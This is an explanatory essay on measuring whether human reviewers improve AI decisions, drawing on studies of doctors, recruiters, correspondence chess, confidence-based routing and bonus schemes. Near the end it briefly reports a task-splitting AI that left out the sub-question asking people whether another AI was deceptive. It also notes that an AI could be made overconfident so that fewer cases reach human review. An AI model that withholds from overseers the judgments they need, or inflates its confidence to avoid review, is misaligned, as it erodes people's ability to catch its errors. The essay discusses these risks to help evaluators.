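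*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes the same problem in an experiment where people could revise an estimate after seeing an AI's recommendation. Those who took longer were more likely to revise, but revising meant moving a slider, which itself took time.

Careful people can also be quick. In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), people who had to engage with the material before they could use an AI finished a later evaluation task in 17.4 minutes on average, compared with 22.2 minutes for people with an ordinary chatbot. Their shorter time wasn't a sign of neglect, but their higher accuracy per minute doesn't prove that they judged better, because working faster can raise that measure by itself.

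A long review doesn't mean that the person noticed anything. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people spent about as long reviewing AI responses that violated a task constraint as reviewing those that didn't (p = 0.94).

Other signs of effort were no more useful in the coding experiment. In 34 of the 43 cases where programmers missed a hidden defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Heart and breathing measurements didn't distinguish caught defects from missed ones, and eye movements gave inconsistent results. Programmers' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen programmers who caught one defect and missed another rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they caught.

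### Replacing the person with chance

Another approach is to work out what the team would have scored if the reviewer had overridden answers at random. Suppose the diagnoses are yes-or-no and someone overrides eight of the AI's 100 answers at random. On average, that person fixes 0.64 errors and spoils 7.36 right answers, so the team scores about 85. Boyd also overrode eight answers, but her team scored 92. She can clearly tell, to some extent, when the AI is wrong, even though the team scored no better than the AI alone.

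The hospital could use the fact that half of the AI's errors are among her eight overrides. If a second doctor read only those eight cases and always judged them correctly, the score would rise to 96. The random replacement for Ames never overrides the AI, so the score stays at 92.

Beating chance is a weak test, since Boyd passes it without improving on the AI. The hospital could also remove the reviewer from a random share of cases and compare the outcomes with those of reviewed cases. That would capture contributions other than overrides, but it is hard to justify where an unreviewed error could injure someone.

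### Does the expert know something the algorithm doesn't?

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives a statistical test of whether a physician's decisions contain information that an algorithm lacks. The test pairs patients who are identical in all the data available to the algorithm. If the physician's decisions contain no extra information, swapping the two decisions in a pair should remove errors about as often as it adds them.

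X is what the algorithm can see, Y is the outcome and Ŷ is the expert's prediction. Alur and colleagues test the hypothesis that Y and Ŷ are independent once X is known. They toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions, count the errors in the new dataset, and repeat this 1,000 times. If the expert's real predictions have fewer errors than nearly all the shuffled ones, they reject the hypothesis. The expert must then be using something that isn't in X.

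One study applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score uses nine facts about each patient, such as blood pressure and pulse. The outcome was whether the patient needed hospital care, defined as having an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, dying within 30 days, or having to come back after being sent home.

The physicians' decisions to admit or discharge were right 55 percent of the time. A rule of admitting everyone with a risk score above 7 was right 79 percent of the time, so judged by accuracy alone, the physicians seemed unnecessary.

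Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts, swapping the physicians' decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only 2. It would have changed nothing in the other 956, because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. A split that uneven would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 tries. So the physicians used information that no algorithm limited to those nine facts could have used. For example, they might have known that a patient was taking blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

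An evaluator can use the same test on a human-AI team by letting X be the AI's answer. Among 1,000 random pairs of patients with the same AI diagnosis, swapping Boyd's two decisions would add errors in about 70 pairs and remove them in about 3. Swapping Ames's decisions would change nothing, because he always approves.

The test shows that useful information exists, but not how to combine it with the algorithm's. Alur and colleagues regard such information as necessary for complementarity, but not sufficient. The test also depends on finding nearly identical cases, which is hard when the AI reads a whole scan or medical record instead of nine facts. An AI with the full record might already have whatever the physicians knew. The test also doesn't account for decisions that change the outcome, as when a patient recovers because a doctor admitted her.

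### Wrong reliance or poor discrimination

Someone who scores below the best possible result may follow the AI too often or too rarely, or follow it about the right number of times but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the loss due to how often people follow the AI from the loss due to which cases they follow it in. The method requires the person's own answer to each case, the AI's answer, the final decision and the correct answer.

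They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person takes the AI's answer. Then they calculate four scores:

- The baseline is the better of the two solo scores.
- The benchmark is what an ideal decision-maker would score by choosing, in each case, whichever of the two answers is more likely to be right given everything visible.
- The constrained benchmark is what the ideal decision-maker would score if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does.
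- The actual score is what the team achieved.

The reliance loss is the benchmark minus the constrained benchmark, and the discrimination loss is the constrained benchmark minus the actual score. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the benchmark minus the baseline, which is the most the team could gain.

Suppose Ames and Boyd each disagree with the AI about 20 patients when they answer alone. Eight of those patients have mentioned something that isn't in the records the AI reads, and the doctor is right about six of them. The doctor is right about only one of the other 12. An ideal decision-maker would side with the doctor on the eight patients and with the AI on the rest. Compared with the AI alone, this would gain six right answers and lose two, for a score of 96.

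| | Ames | Boyd |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 92 | 92 |
| Disagreements in which the doctor follows the AI | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Ideal score at that rate | 92 | 96 |
| Points lost to wrong reliance | 4 | 0 |
| Points lost to poor discrimination | 0 | 4 |

Ames loses all four available points by following the AI too often. Boyd follows it exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker but in the wrong cases. Telling her to trust the AI more or less in general wouldn't recover her points, but teaching her that her own judgment is best when a patient has told her something new might.

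Guo and colleagues reanalyzed three earlier experiments. In one, on spotting deceptive hotel reviews, the benchmark was barely above the baseline because people's own answers added little to the AI's. Even participants who made the best use of the AI could barely have beaten it, so the experiment was a poor test of complementarity.

They also reanalyzed the law school admission questions from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it slightly too often, but this caused very little of their loss. Most came from following it on the wrong questions. In a third experiment, on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss. Asking for an answer first may fix how often people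 follow the AI without helping them choose when to follow it.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, as with written reviews. Treating each case as unique makes the benchmark too high, because the ideal decision-maker then effectively knows the answers in advance, while grouping similar cases makes it too low. Guo and colleagues recommend calculating it both ways. The method also assumes that the final answer is either the person's or the AI's, so it doesn't suit estimates that fall between the two, and it can't show whether people misjudged the AI or themselves.

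### How many cases it takes

Suppose a team scores 93 percent and the AI alone scores 92. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, with separate sets of cases for the team and the AI, an evaluator needs

7.85 × (0.92 × 0.08 + 0.93 × 0.07) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 10,900 cases in each arm

The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and the chosen chance of detecting a real difference. The terms in brackets are the random variation in the two scores, and 0.01 is the difference to detect. Halving that difference would quadruple the number of cases needed.

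Scoring the AI and the team on the same cases is much cheaper, because only the cases where the person changed the result matter. If the person fixes 2 percent of the answers and spoils 1 percent, the evaluator needs

7.85 × (0.02 + 0.01) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,400 cases

The number of cases needed to detect a person's contribution rises with how often they override the AI. A person who corrects the AI's answer in 6 percent of cases and spoils it in 5 percent adds one percentage point of accuracy, but detecting that gain takes about 8,600 cases.

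These figures assume that cases are independent. If each doctor reads 20 cases and results from the same doctor are slightly correlated (0.05), the evaluator needs nearly twice as many cases.

Most studies are far smaller. The 16 studies of language models that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110, and only three had more than 1,000. Most were designed to compare people with and without AI, where the differences may be larger. A study of the median size would often miss a one-point gain over the AI alone.

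Even a large dataset can fail to show whether the person adds anything. In the study of inflammatory lesions, one of the seven clinical datasets that Campagner and colleagues analyzed, clinicians made 4,480 decisions. They corrected 339 of the AI's errors but changed 360 of its right answers to wrong ones, so the team scored half a percentage point below the AI. The two counts could easily differ by 50 by chance alone. Detecting a true difference of half a percentage point at that rate of overriding would take about 49,000 decisions, and more in practice because the clinicians all judged the same 30 cases.

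A result of "no different from the AI alone" therefore often means that the study didn't measure the difference precisely enough. If Boyd's 100 patients were the whole study, her result would be consistent with anything from a loss of about 5.5 points to a gain of about 5.5. An evaluator claiming that a person adds nothing should decide beforehand what gain would be worth having, then show that the whole range of plausible effects falls below it.

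Telling Ames from Boyd takes far fewer cases. In 300 cases, Boyd would override about 24 answers and Ames none. Someone who overrides none in 300 cases probably has a true override rate below 1 percent. Ten thousand more cases wouldn't reveal a real difference between Ames's and Boyd's team scores, because their true scores are the same.

### Looking for value in rare cases

Suppose 50 of every 10,000 patients have a rare and dangerous condition. The AI diagnoses 20 of the 50 correctly, and Boyd corrects 15 of the other 30. This adds 0.15 percentage points to the team score. If she also makes 15 of the AI's correct answers wrong for the other 9,950 patients, the average gain is zero, and averaging over more patients won't reveal that she saved 15 people from a missed diagnosis.

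An evaluator can find out whether the person adds anything by deliberately collecting rare cases. Correcting 30 percent of the AI's answers on these cases is a large enough effect to detect with about 26 patients who have the condition. A random sample would need about 5,200 patients to include that many. The evaluator also needs a sample of patients without the condition, to measure how often Boyd changes the AI's correct answers to wrong ones. She can then report the results for each group separately and calculate the overall score by weighting each group by how common it is, here 0.005 and 0.995.

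Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error a person prevents. From the emergency-room results, we estimate that about 420 of every 1,000 patients with bleeding need hospital care. The physicians would send home about 4 of those 420, whereas the most accurate rule would send home about 113. The physicians would also admit about 440 people who didn't need hospital care, compared with 93 under the rule. A hospital might well accept those extra admissions to miss fewer patients, but the physicians' caution alone doesn't show that they are needed. A more cautious rule, which admits everyone with a risk score above 1, misses only about 8 of the 420 and is still slightly more accurate than the physicians. The stronger evidence for the physicians is that they could tell apart patients with the same score.

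To sample rare cases, the evaluator has to know where to look for them. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) group cases that look the same to an algorithm and check whether human judgment adds anything within each group. In their data, algorithms often beat people on average, but people improved the predictions for some cases, which the researchers could identify in advance. The evaluator can also start with past accidents and cases where the AI reports low confidence.

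Choosing the groups after seeing the results would exaggerate the person's value, because any reviewer will have done well on some kind of case by luck. The evaluator should pick the groups using half of the data and measure the person's contribution on the other half. She should also mix the rare cases in with many ordinary ones, because a doctor who sees a condition in every fourth scan may look for it harder than one who sees it once in 200.

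## Removing the person, or changing the work so that the person matters

When tests show that a doctor spoils more of the AI's diagnoses than she fixes, a hospital can take her out of the process or change her job so that she has something to add.

### The case for removal

If overrides introduce more errors than they fix, stopping them gives more right answers, sooner and at lower cost. Collins drew this conclusion about the recruiters, who scored about 74 percent when they could override an AI that scored 85 percent alone.

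The argument for removing the person can hold even when the person helps a little. Nielsen (2025), in *When Humans Add Negative Value*, imagines an AI that gets 95 percent of answers right instantly and at almost no cost. A team with the same AI gets 96 percent right but needs 30 minutes of expensive labor per task. Nielsen, a usability expert, thinks a company would be right to automate. In his example, the person works 50 hours for each extra right answer, which is worthwhile to catch a cancer early but not to file a product review in the right category. So the case for removal depends on how much an error matters as well as on the scores.

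Nielsen also describes a "Trough of Mediocrity." An AI passes the average professional well before it passes the best, and during that period most people make its work worse, even if they are good at their jobs. His evidence is mainly the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and other studies of older models, but people should override the AI harmfully more often as it improves.

Removing the person is also more honest. A hospital that keeps a doctor who approves everything the AI reports lets patients believe that a doctor checked their scans. If the hospital removes her, it has to decide openly whether the AI is good enough to work alone.

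People would still have some role in the work. Nielsen separates agency, which is deciding what to do, from judgment, which is deciding how to do it and whether the result is good. He thinks judgment is losing value quickly, while agency is essential for now.

### When human partners stopped helping chess engines

Supporters of removal often cite chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. For some years afterwards, a strong player working with a chess program (a "centaur") could beat a program working alone. Nielsen says this lasted about a decade.

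Correspondence chess is a good check on that date because players may use computers freely and can think about a move for days or weeks, as The Spectator's chess column explains. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship in this form of the game, puts the end of human help much later.

Edwards describes two wins in which he found something the engines had missed. In one, an opening book recommended castling, and the engines of the time agreed because White would be a pawn ahead. But Black could then set up a blockade and draw the endgame. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached a winning endgame that lay too far ahead for the engines to evaluate. In the other, from 2017, he played what he calls a "human inspired and computer confirmed" move that seemed at first glance to lose a piece.

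Edwards says engines based on neural networks changed this. In a game from the world final that began in 2020, he spent dozens of moves trying to make his opponent push a pawn to a weak square. He believes he could have forced it, but he would have needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The rules allow a draw after 50, and the game was drawn. He won the championship with only two more wins than losses, and one win came from a clerical error. Strong events now regularly end without a win. In 2023, he wrote that people could still beat the engines two years earlier, which puts the change at around 2021, more than 20 years after Deep Blue's victory.

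Some people disagree. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* claims that even commercial engines can't find what centaurs find, but it recommends a database that ChessBase sells and predates the engines Edwards describes. In an online discussion, *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a former highly ranked player says people still help by finding mistakes in opening books and comparing several engines, but concedes that this takes a lot of time.

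When both sides have excellent engines, a player may add a little and still fail to win, so the draws don't prove that people add nothing. No engine enters the championship alone, so there is no AI-alone score to compare with the teams' scores. Nielsen cites a 2024 analysis, without identifying it, in which grandmasters who departed from the engine's moves won about 1 percent less often.

Edwards also contributed differently from a doctor who overrides a diagnosis. He prepared both of his winning moves through research before the game and used engines to check at least one. People may be useful for longer when they have time to look for what the AI has missed than when they have to approve or reject its answers one by one.

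### The replies to removal

Objections to removing people from other kinds of work start from how that work differs from chess. A chess engine has the whole board as input, the rules don't change, and a blunder injures nobody.

The AI may lack information that the doctor has. A patient may tell the doctor something that isn't in the record, and the emergency physicians in Alur and colleagues' study knew things that the risk score left out. The AI may also make rare but serious errors, so a doctor who adds nothing on average may still prevent a few of them.

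An AI-alone score comes from past cases and may no longer apply after a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating a different group of patients. A doctor who still examines patients might notice that the AI has become worse.

Accountability is another reason to keep a person on the team. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond AI advice* that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically accountable.

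Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped propose centaur evaluations, gives an economic reason to keep people in the work. He argues that when AI replaces workers, they lose bargaining power and depend more on whoever controls the technology. If employers still need them, workers can insist on a share of the gains. This argument doesn't require the team to score higher than the AI alone.

### When a person should withhold deference

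Philosophers call one version of the case for removal the track-record argument. The argument is that if an authority is reliably better than you at answering some kind of question, you will be right most often by adopting its answer in place of your own reasoning, and mixing the two will lower your accuracy. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies this argument to AI and then argues against it.

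Lange thinks full deference is riskier with an AI than with a human expert. A person may assume that a very accurate AI has already considered whatever she knows, so she doesn't mention it. Human experts hesitate or contradict themselves when a question is beyond their expertise, which warns others to be careful, but he says AI systems lack such signs. An AI may also give an answer without reasons, so a doctor who adopts it doesn't understand her own diagnosis.

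Lange proposes treating the AI's answer as a strong reason among others. In practice, his rule is to defer unless one of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same error.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has reasons of her own that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

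This rule would have stopped most of the recruiters' harmful overrides, because they saw only the application and had little reason to think they knew something the AI didn't. It would have let the emergency physicians override the risk score. But it also demands a lot of effort from the user, since a doctor has to examine the patient before she can know whether she has information the AI lacks.

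Lange thinks few current AI systems have earned this kind of default trust. He thinks some narrow medical imaging systems come close, provided they have passed rigorous clinical testing and doctors have a way to question unusual results.

### The legal duty to keep someone who can override

In the European Union, employers won't always be free to remove the person. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Another article requires the organization using the system to choose competent, trained staff with enough authority.

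The listed high-risk uses include decisions about employment, credit, education and the administration of justice. The duties for these uses were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law moved them to December 2, 2027. From that date, a company that uses a high-risk AI to assess job applicants will need someone who can override it, even if that person's overrides lower the score.

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, stresses that the human reviewer must be able to overturn the AI's output, not just be present. But a regulator can't easily observe that ability. It can see that the company appointed and trained a reviewer, but the same could be true of a reviewer who approves everything. A better test would be to plant errors in the output and see whether the reviewer catches them.

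Bauer illustrates the duty failing with the crossover study of knee MRI scans described earlier. The study is a poor example because its clinicians still beat the AI alone.

### If the person approves everything

The accuracy arguments for keeping a person fail if she approves everything. She won't catch a rare disaster, notice that a new scanner is causing the AI to make errors, or use what the patient told her. A doctor who types the patient's remark into the system before the AI answers is the exception, because she has contributed information even if she then accepts the diagnosis without reading it.

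Having a person approve each of the AI's diagnoses preserves responsibility only weakly. An injured patient has someone to complain about, but the approver had no real influence on the diagnosis, and blaming the approver may shield the hospital and the AI's developer. The hospital could instead make a manager answerable for the AI as a whole, without requiring approval of each diagnosis.

Brynjolfsson's argument about bargaining power concerns workers whom employers need for their skills. An employer who needs only a legally required signature can hire anyone allowed to give it and can stop hiring when the rule changes, so the signer's bargaining power lasts only as long as the rule.

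So most of the reasons for keeping a person apply only if that person does something the AI doesn't. Researchers have tested several ways to arrange work so that this happens.

### Leaving the AI's confident cases to the AI

Agarwal and colleagues divided cases between people and an AI according to the AI's confidence. Their participants judged whether statements were true or false. They could see a link to a web search and the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true.

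Let x be the AI's estimate and V(x) the share of statements that people judge correctly after seeing it. If the AI's estimates are calibrated, following them gives the right answer with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The AI should therefore decide alone whenever

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

If the AI gives a statement a 97 percent chance of being true, and people who see that figure are right 90 percent of the time, the AI should decide. If it gives 60 percent, and people are then right 72 percent of the time, a person should decide.

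Agarwal and colleagues measured V in one experiment and used it to choose five designs, which they tested in a second. The best design left the AI to decide the cases where it was confident and showed people its estimate on the rest. This design was significantly more accurate than the AI alone, so people did contribute. But hiding the AI's estimate on the cases people judged made no detectable difference. Nearly all the gain came from dividing the cases between people and the AI rather than from having them work on the same one.

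When the AI was confident, people did worse than the AI because they gave too much weight to their own impressions. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own knowledge, and they found little sign that people distrusted the AI.

Dividing the cases makes it less attractive to accept the AI's answers without checking them. Someone who copies an AI that is 55 percent sure will be right only 55 percent of the time, so she gains much more from checking than she would if the AI were 99 percent sure.

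But the gain depended on the AI. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, the best design would still leave a substantial, though much smaller, share of cases to people, but would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. The estimate assumes that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from the old one, which the researchers did not test in a new experiment.

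A designer could game this system by making the AI overconfident, so that it keeps more cases and the company pays for fewer hours of work. The system is also weak against rare failures, because cases the AI gets confidently wrong never reach a person. An employer can guard against both problems by having people judge a random sample of the confident cases.

### Combining answers that people and the AI give separately

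An employer can also have the person answer without seeing the AI's answer and then combine the two, so that the person can't just approve the AI's.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tests this on questions about knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. For each question, the researchers took GPT-5-mini's most common answer from 20 attempts and the majority answer of three online workers. One kind of rule used the workers' answer only when the AI's confidence was low enough, and another also required the workers to be confident enough. The AI alone got 68.9 percent right, and the best rule got 69.3 percent.

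That gain amounts to about four of the 952 test questions, and the researchers say the study was far too small to detect it reliably. A larger gain was possible, because the AI was wrong and the people were right on 8.9 percent of the questions. Someone who always knew whom to follow would have scored about 78 percent. The rules couldn't identify those questions because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so dividing cases by confidence would fail there too.

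Berger and colleagues' "hybrid confirmation tree" does not use confidence. A person and an AI answer separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers compared this with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. They used ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos, with more than 41,000 human decisions. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

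The advantage comes from how each arrangement settles disagreements. The averages give roughly these numbers of right answers per 100 cases.

| | AI right, person wrong (21 cases) | AI wrong, person right (13 cases) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who sees the AI's advice | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Second person breaks the tie | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| AI alone | 21 | 0 | 21 |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer, whether it was right or wrong. The second person had no answer to defend, so she sided with the AI more often, including when it was wrong. On average, the tree did about as well as the AI alone, and it needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases. Its results varied between datasets, so it may beat the AI on some tasks.

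Arithmetic shows when to expect that. If the three answers are independent and the question is yes-or-no, the tree is right whenever at least two of the three are right. With P_AI for the AI's accuracy and P_H for each person's,

tree's accuracy = P_AI × (1 − (1 − P_H)²) + (1 − P_AI) × P_H²

With two doctors who are each right 80 percent of the time, the tree is right 92.8 percent of the time if the AI alone is right 90 percent of the time. If the AI alone is right 98 percent of the time, the tree lowers accuracy to 95.4 percent. It stops helping once the AI's accuracy passes about 94 percent, or earlier if people and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

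Berger and colleagues built the tree afterwards from answers people had given on their own, so nobody in the study used it. In practice, a doctor who knows that a colleague will settle disagreements might put in less effort, or ask another chatbot for her "independent" answer. A hospital would have some protection, because the tree records each doctor's own answers and the AI's on every case. The hospital could always score them separately and see whether a doctor's accuracy was falling.

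### Overriding only when certain

Peng and colleagues suggest another design, in which the AI makes every decision unless the person is certain that it is wrong. For example, a radiologist should override an AI that reports a healthy left lung in a patient whose left lung was removed years ago.

The suggestion comes from a theorem, so it doesn't show that people can follow the rule. People can be confident and wrong, as the programmers who missed hidden defects usually were. Someone who dislikes the rule can also claim to be certain whenever she disagrees.

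An employer could ask anyone who overrides the AI for a written reason that fits one of Lange's four conditions, and later check how many of the "certain" overrides were right. If people were truly certain, nearly all of those overrides should be right.

This design doesn't show whether the person is rubber-stamping the AI's answers. Even a careful person would seldom override the AI, so without planted errors it would take a long time to tell them from a careless person who never does.

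### Help that doesn't hand over the answer

An AI can help people think without telling them its conclusion. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* builds on a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, who found that just showing people the AI's output often didn't help. They got better results than either people or the AI alone by combining people's answers with the AI's and giving people help designed for the task.

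The newer study tested two kinds of help on questions where the AI was least confident. In one, people saw the two answers the AI rated most likely, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the AI's 37.7 percent, a lead of less than one question on the 122-question test.

Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had got right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on questions it had got wrong. People also tended to fix on the first of the two answers, even when the second was right. Two answers with explanations can therefore work much like a single recommendation.

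In the other kind of help, the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones on average, sent people the parts it was unsure about, and then combined the answers. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long documents and by 10 points on factual questions that needed a search, but lowered it by about 42 points on graduate-level science questions.

Accuracy fell to zero on the questions that asked people to judge whether an AI in a conversation was being deceptive. The AI that split these questions into parts made the parts about the conversation's topic, such as gardening advice, so nobody was asked whether the other AI was being deceptive. An AI that chooses which parts people see can leave out the part where their judgment matters, even if it doesn't intend to mislead.

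### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein and colleagues tried to change the incentive that leads people to accept an answer they could improve on. In their model of effort, described earlier, a person who values her effort at λ and is right with probability P_H should receive a bonus of λ/P_H for each case she solves correctly herself. This removes the incentive to accept the AI's answer just to save effort. If λ is 0.02 and she is right 90 percent of the time, the bonus is about 0.022.

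One experiment tested bonuses with 180 online workers, 60 for each of three pay schemes. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could accept the answer or choose a category themselves.

- Without a bonus, participants earned 6 pence for each right answer.
- With the flat bonus, they earned 3 pence for each right answer and 3 pence more if they had chosen to solve it themselves.
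- With the targeted bonus, they also earned 3 pence for each right answer, and 6 pence more for solving it themselves, but only where the AI's confidence was low.

Participants could earn at most £1.80 under each scheme. The researchers chose ten photographs on which people usually did better than the AI, ten on which the AI did better, and ten on which the two did about equally well.

| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
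|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer, where people do better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Accepted the AI's answer, where the AI does better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Right, where people do better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Right, where the AI does better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Right, all photographs | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
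| Photographs finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The targeted bonus reduced overreliance, since people accepted fewer of the AI's answers on the photographs where they do better than it. They also accepted fewer on the photographs where the AI does better, though the drop was smaller than with the flat bonus.

People gamed the flat bonus, since they could choose to solve a photograph, give the answer the AI had just shown them, and collect the extra 3 pence. Some of the 45.4 percent must be honest agreement, because people who look carefully will often reach the AI's answer. But some participants said they chose to solve photographs just to get the bonus. The targeted bonus was harder to game because it wasn't available where the AI was confident and copying was safest.

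The evidence that the targeted bonus made people more accurate is weak. Holstein and colleagues report its one-point gain over no bonus as highly significant (t = 5.04), but they also give its size as 0.09 standard deviations, which would normally produce a t of about 0.5 with two groups of 60 people. The way they weighted participants probably made the result look more certain than it is. By the same reckoning, even the 7.5-point gain where people do better could be chance. The changes in how often people accepted the AI's answers overall, and in how often they copied it under the flat bonus, are far too large to be chance.

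The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photographs finished gives about 16 correct answers per person with no bonus, 17 with the flat bonus and 15 with the targeted one. An employer who needs many decisions in a short time might prefer not to pay the targeted bonus.

Paying only for right answers that differ from the AI's would stop the copying, but someone who checks carefully and finds that the AI is right would earn nothing. These bonuses also require the employer to eventually learn the right answer, which is easier in image sorting than in hiring.

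### Scoring teams by uplift over the better solo score

The redesigns above change the work. An evaluator could also change the score, by ranking teams on

uplift = team score − the higher of the AI-alone and human-alone scores

The doctor who approves every diagnosis from an AI that is 90 percent accurate scores 90 on an ordinary leaderboard and zero on this one. As with the recruiters, discouraging overrides can raise a negative uplift to zero, but no higher. If a team's uplift stays below zero, whichever partner scores higher alone should do the task, so the measure also shows when removing a partner would raise the score.

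Uplift, the team's score minus the AI's score alone, is a bad way to choose a system. A team that scores 65 percent with an AI that scores 60 percent has an uplift of 5 points, while a doctor who approves everything from a 95 percent AI has none. Patients would be better off with the second system. A hospital also needs to know how many diagnoses will be right.

A weak AI-alone baseline also inflates uplift. Suppose an evaluator tests the AI alone with a one-line prompt and no patient history, and it scores 84. In the team condition, the software gives the same AI the full history, the doctor approves every answer, and the team scores 90. The uplift is 6 points, but the doctor contributed none of it. Testing the AI alone with the full history would reduce the uplift to zero.

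Testing with an outdated model has the same effect. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking task, dividing the work between people and GPT-4o clearly beat GPT-4o alone. In 2026, that result would still show that people improve on GPT-4o, but a company that hired people because of it would gain almost nothing over using GPT-5.6 Sol alone. Choosing tasks because current models fail at them carries the same risk, since models improve.

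An evaluator can report the team's uplift over two AI baselines. Comparing the team with the AI it used, given the same tools, information and number of attempts, shows whether the person improved on that AI. Comparing the team with the best AI the buyer could run without a person shows whether the buyer needs the team. The evaluator will have to rerun the second baseline whenever a better model comes out, but that takes no new participants, so it costs far less than repeating the study.
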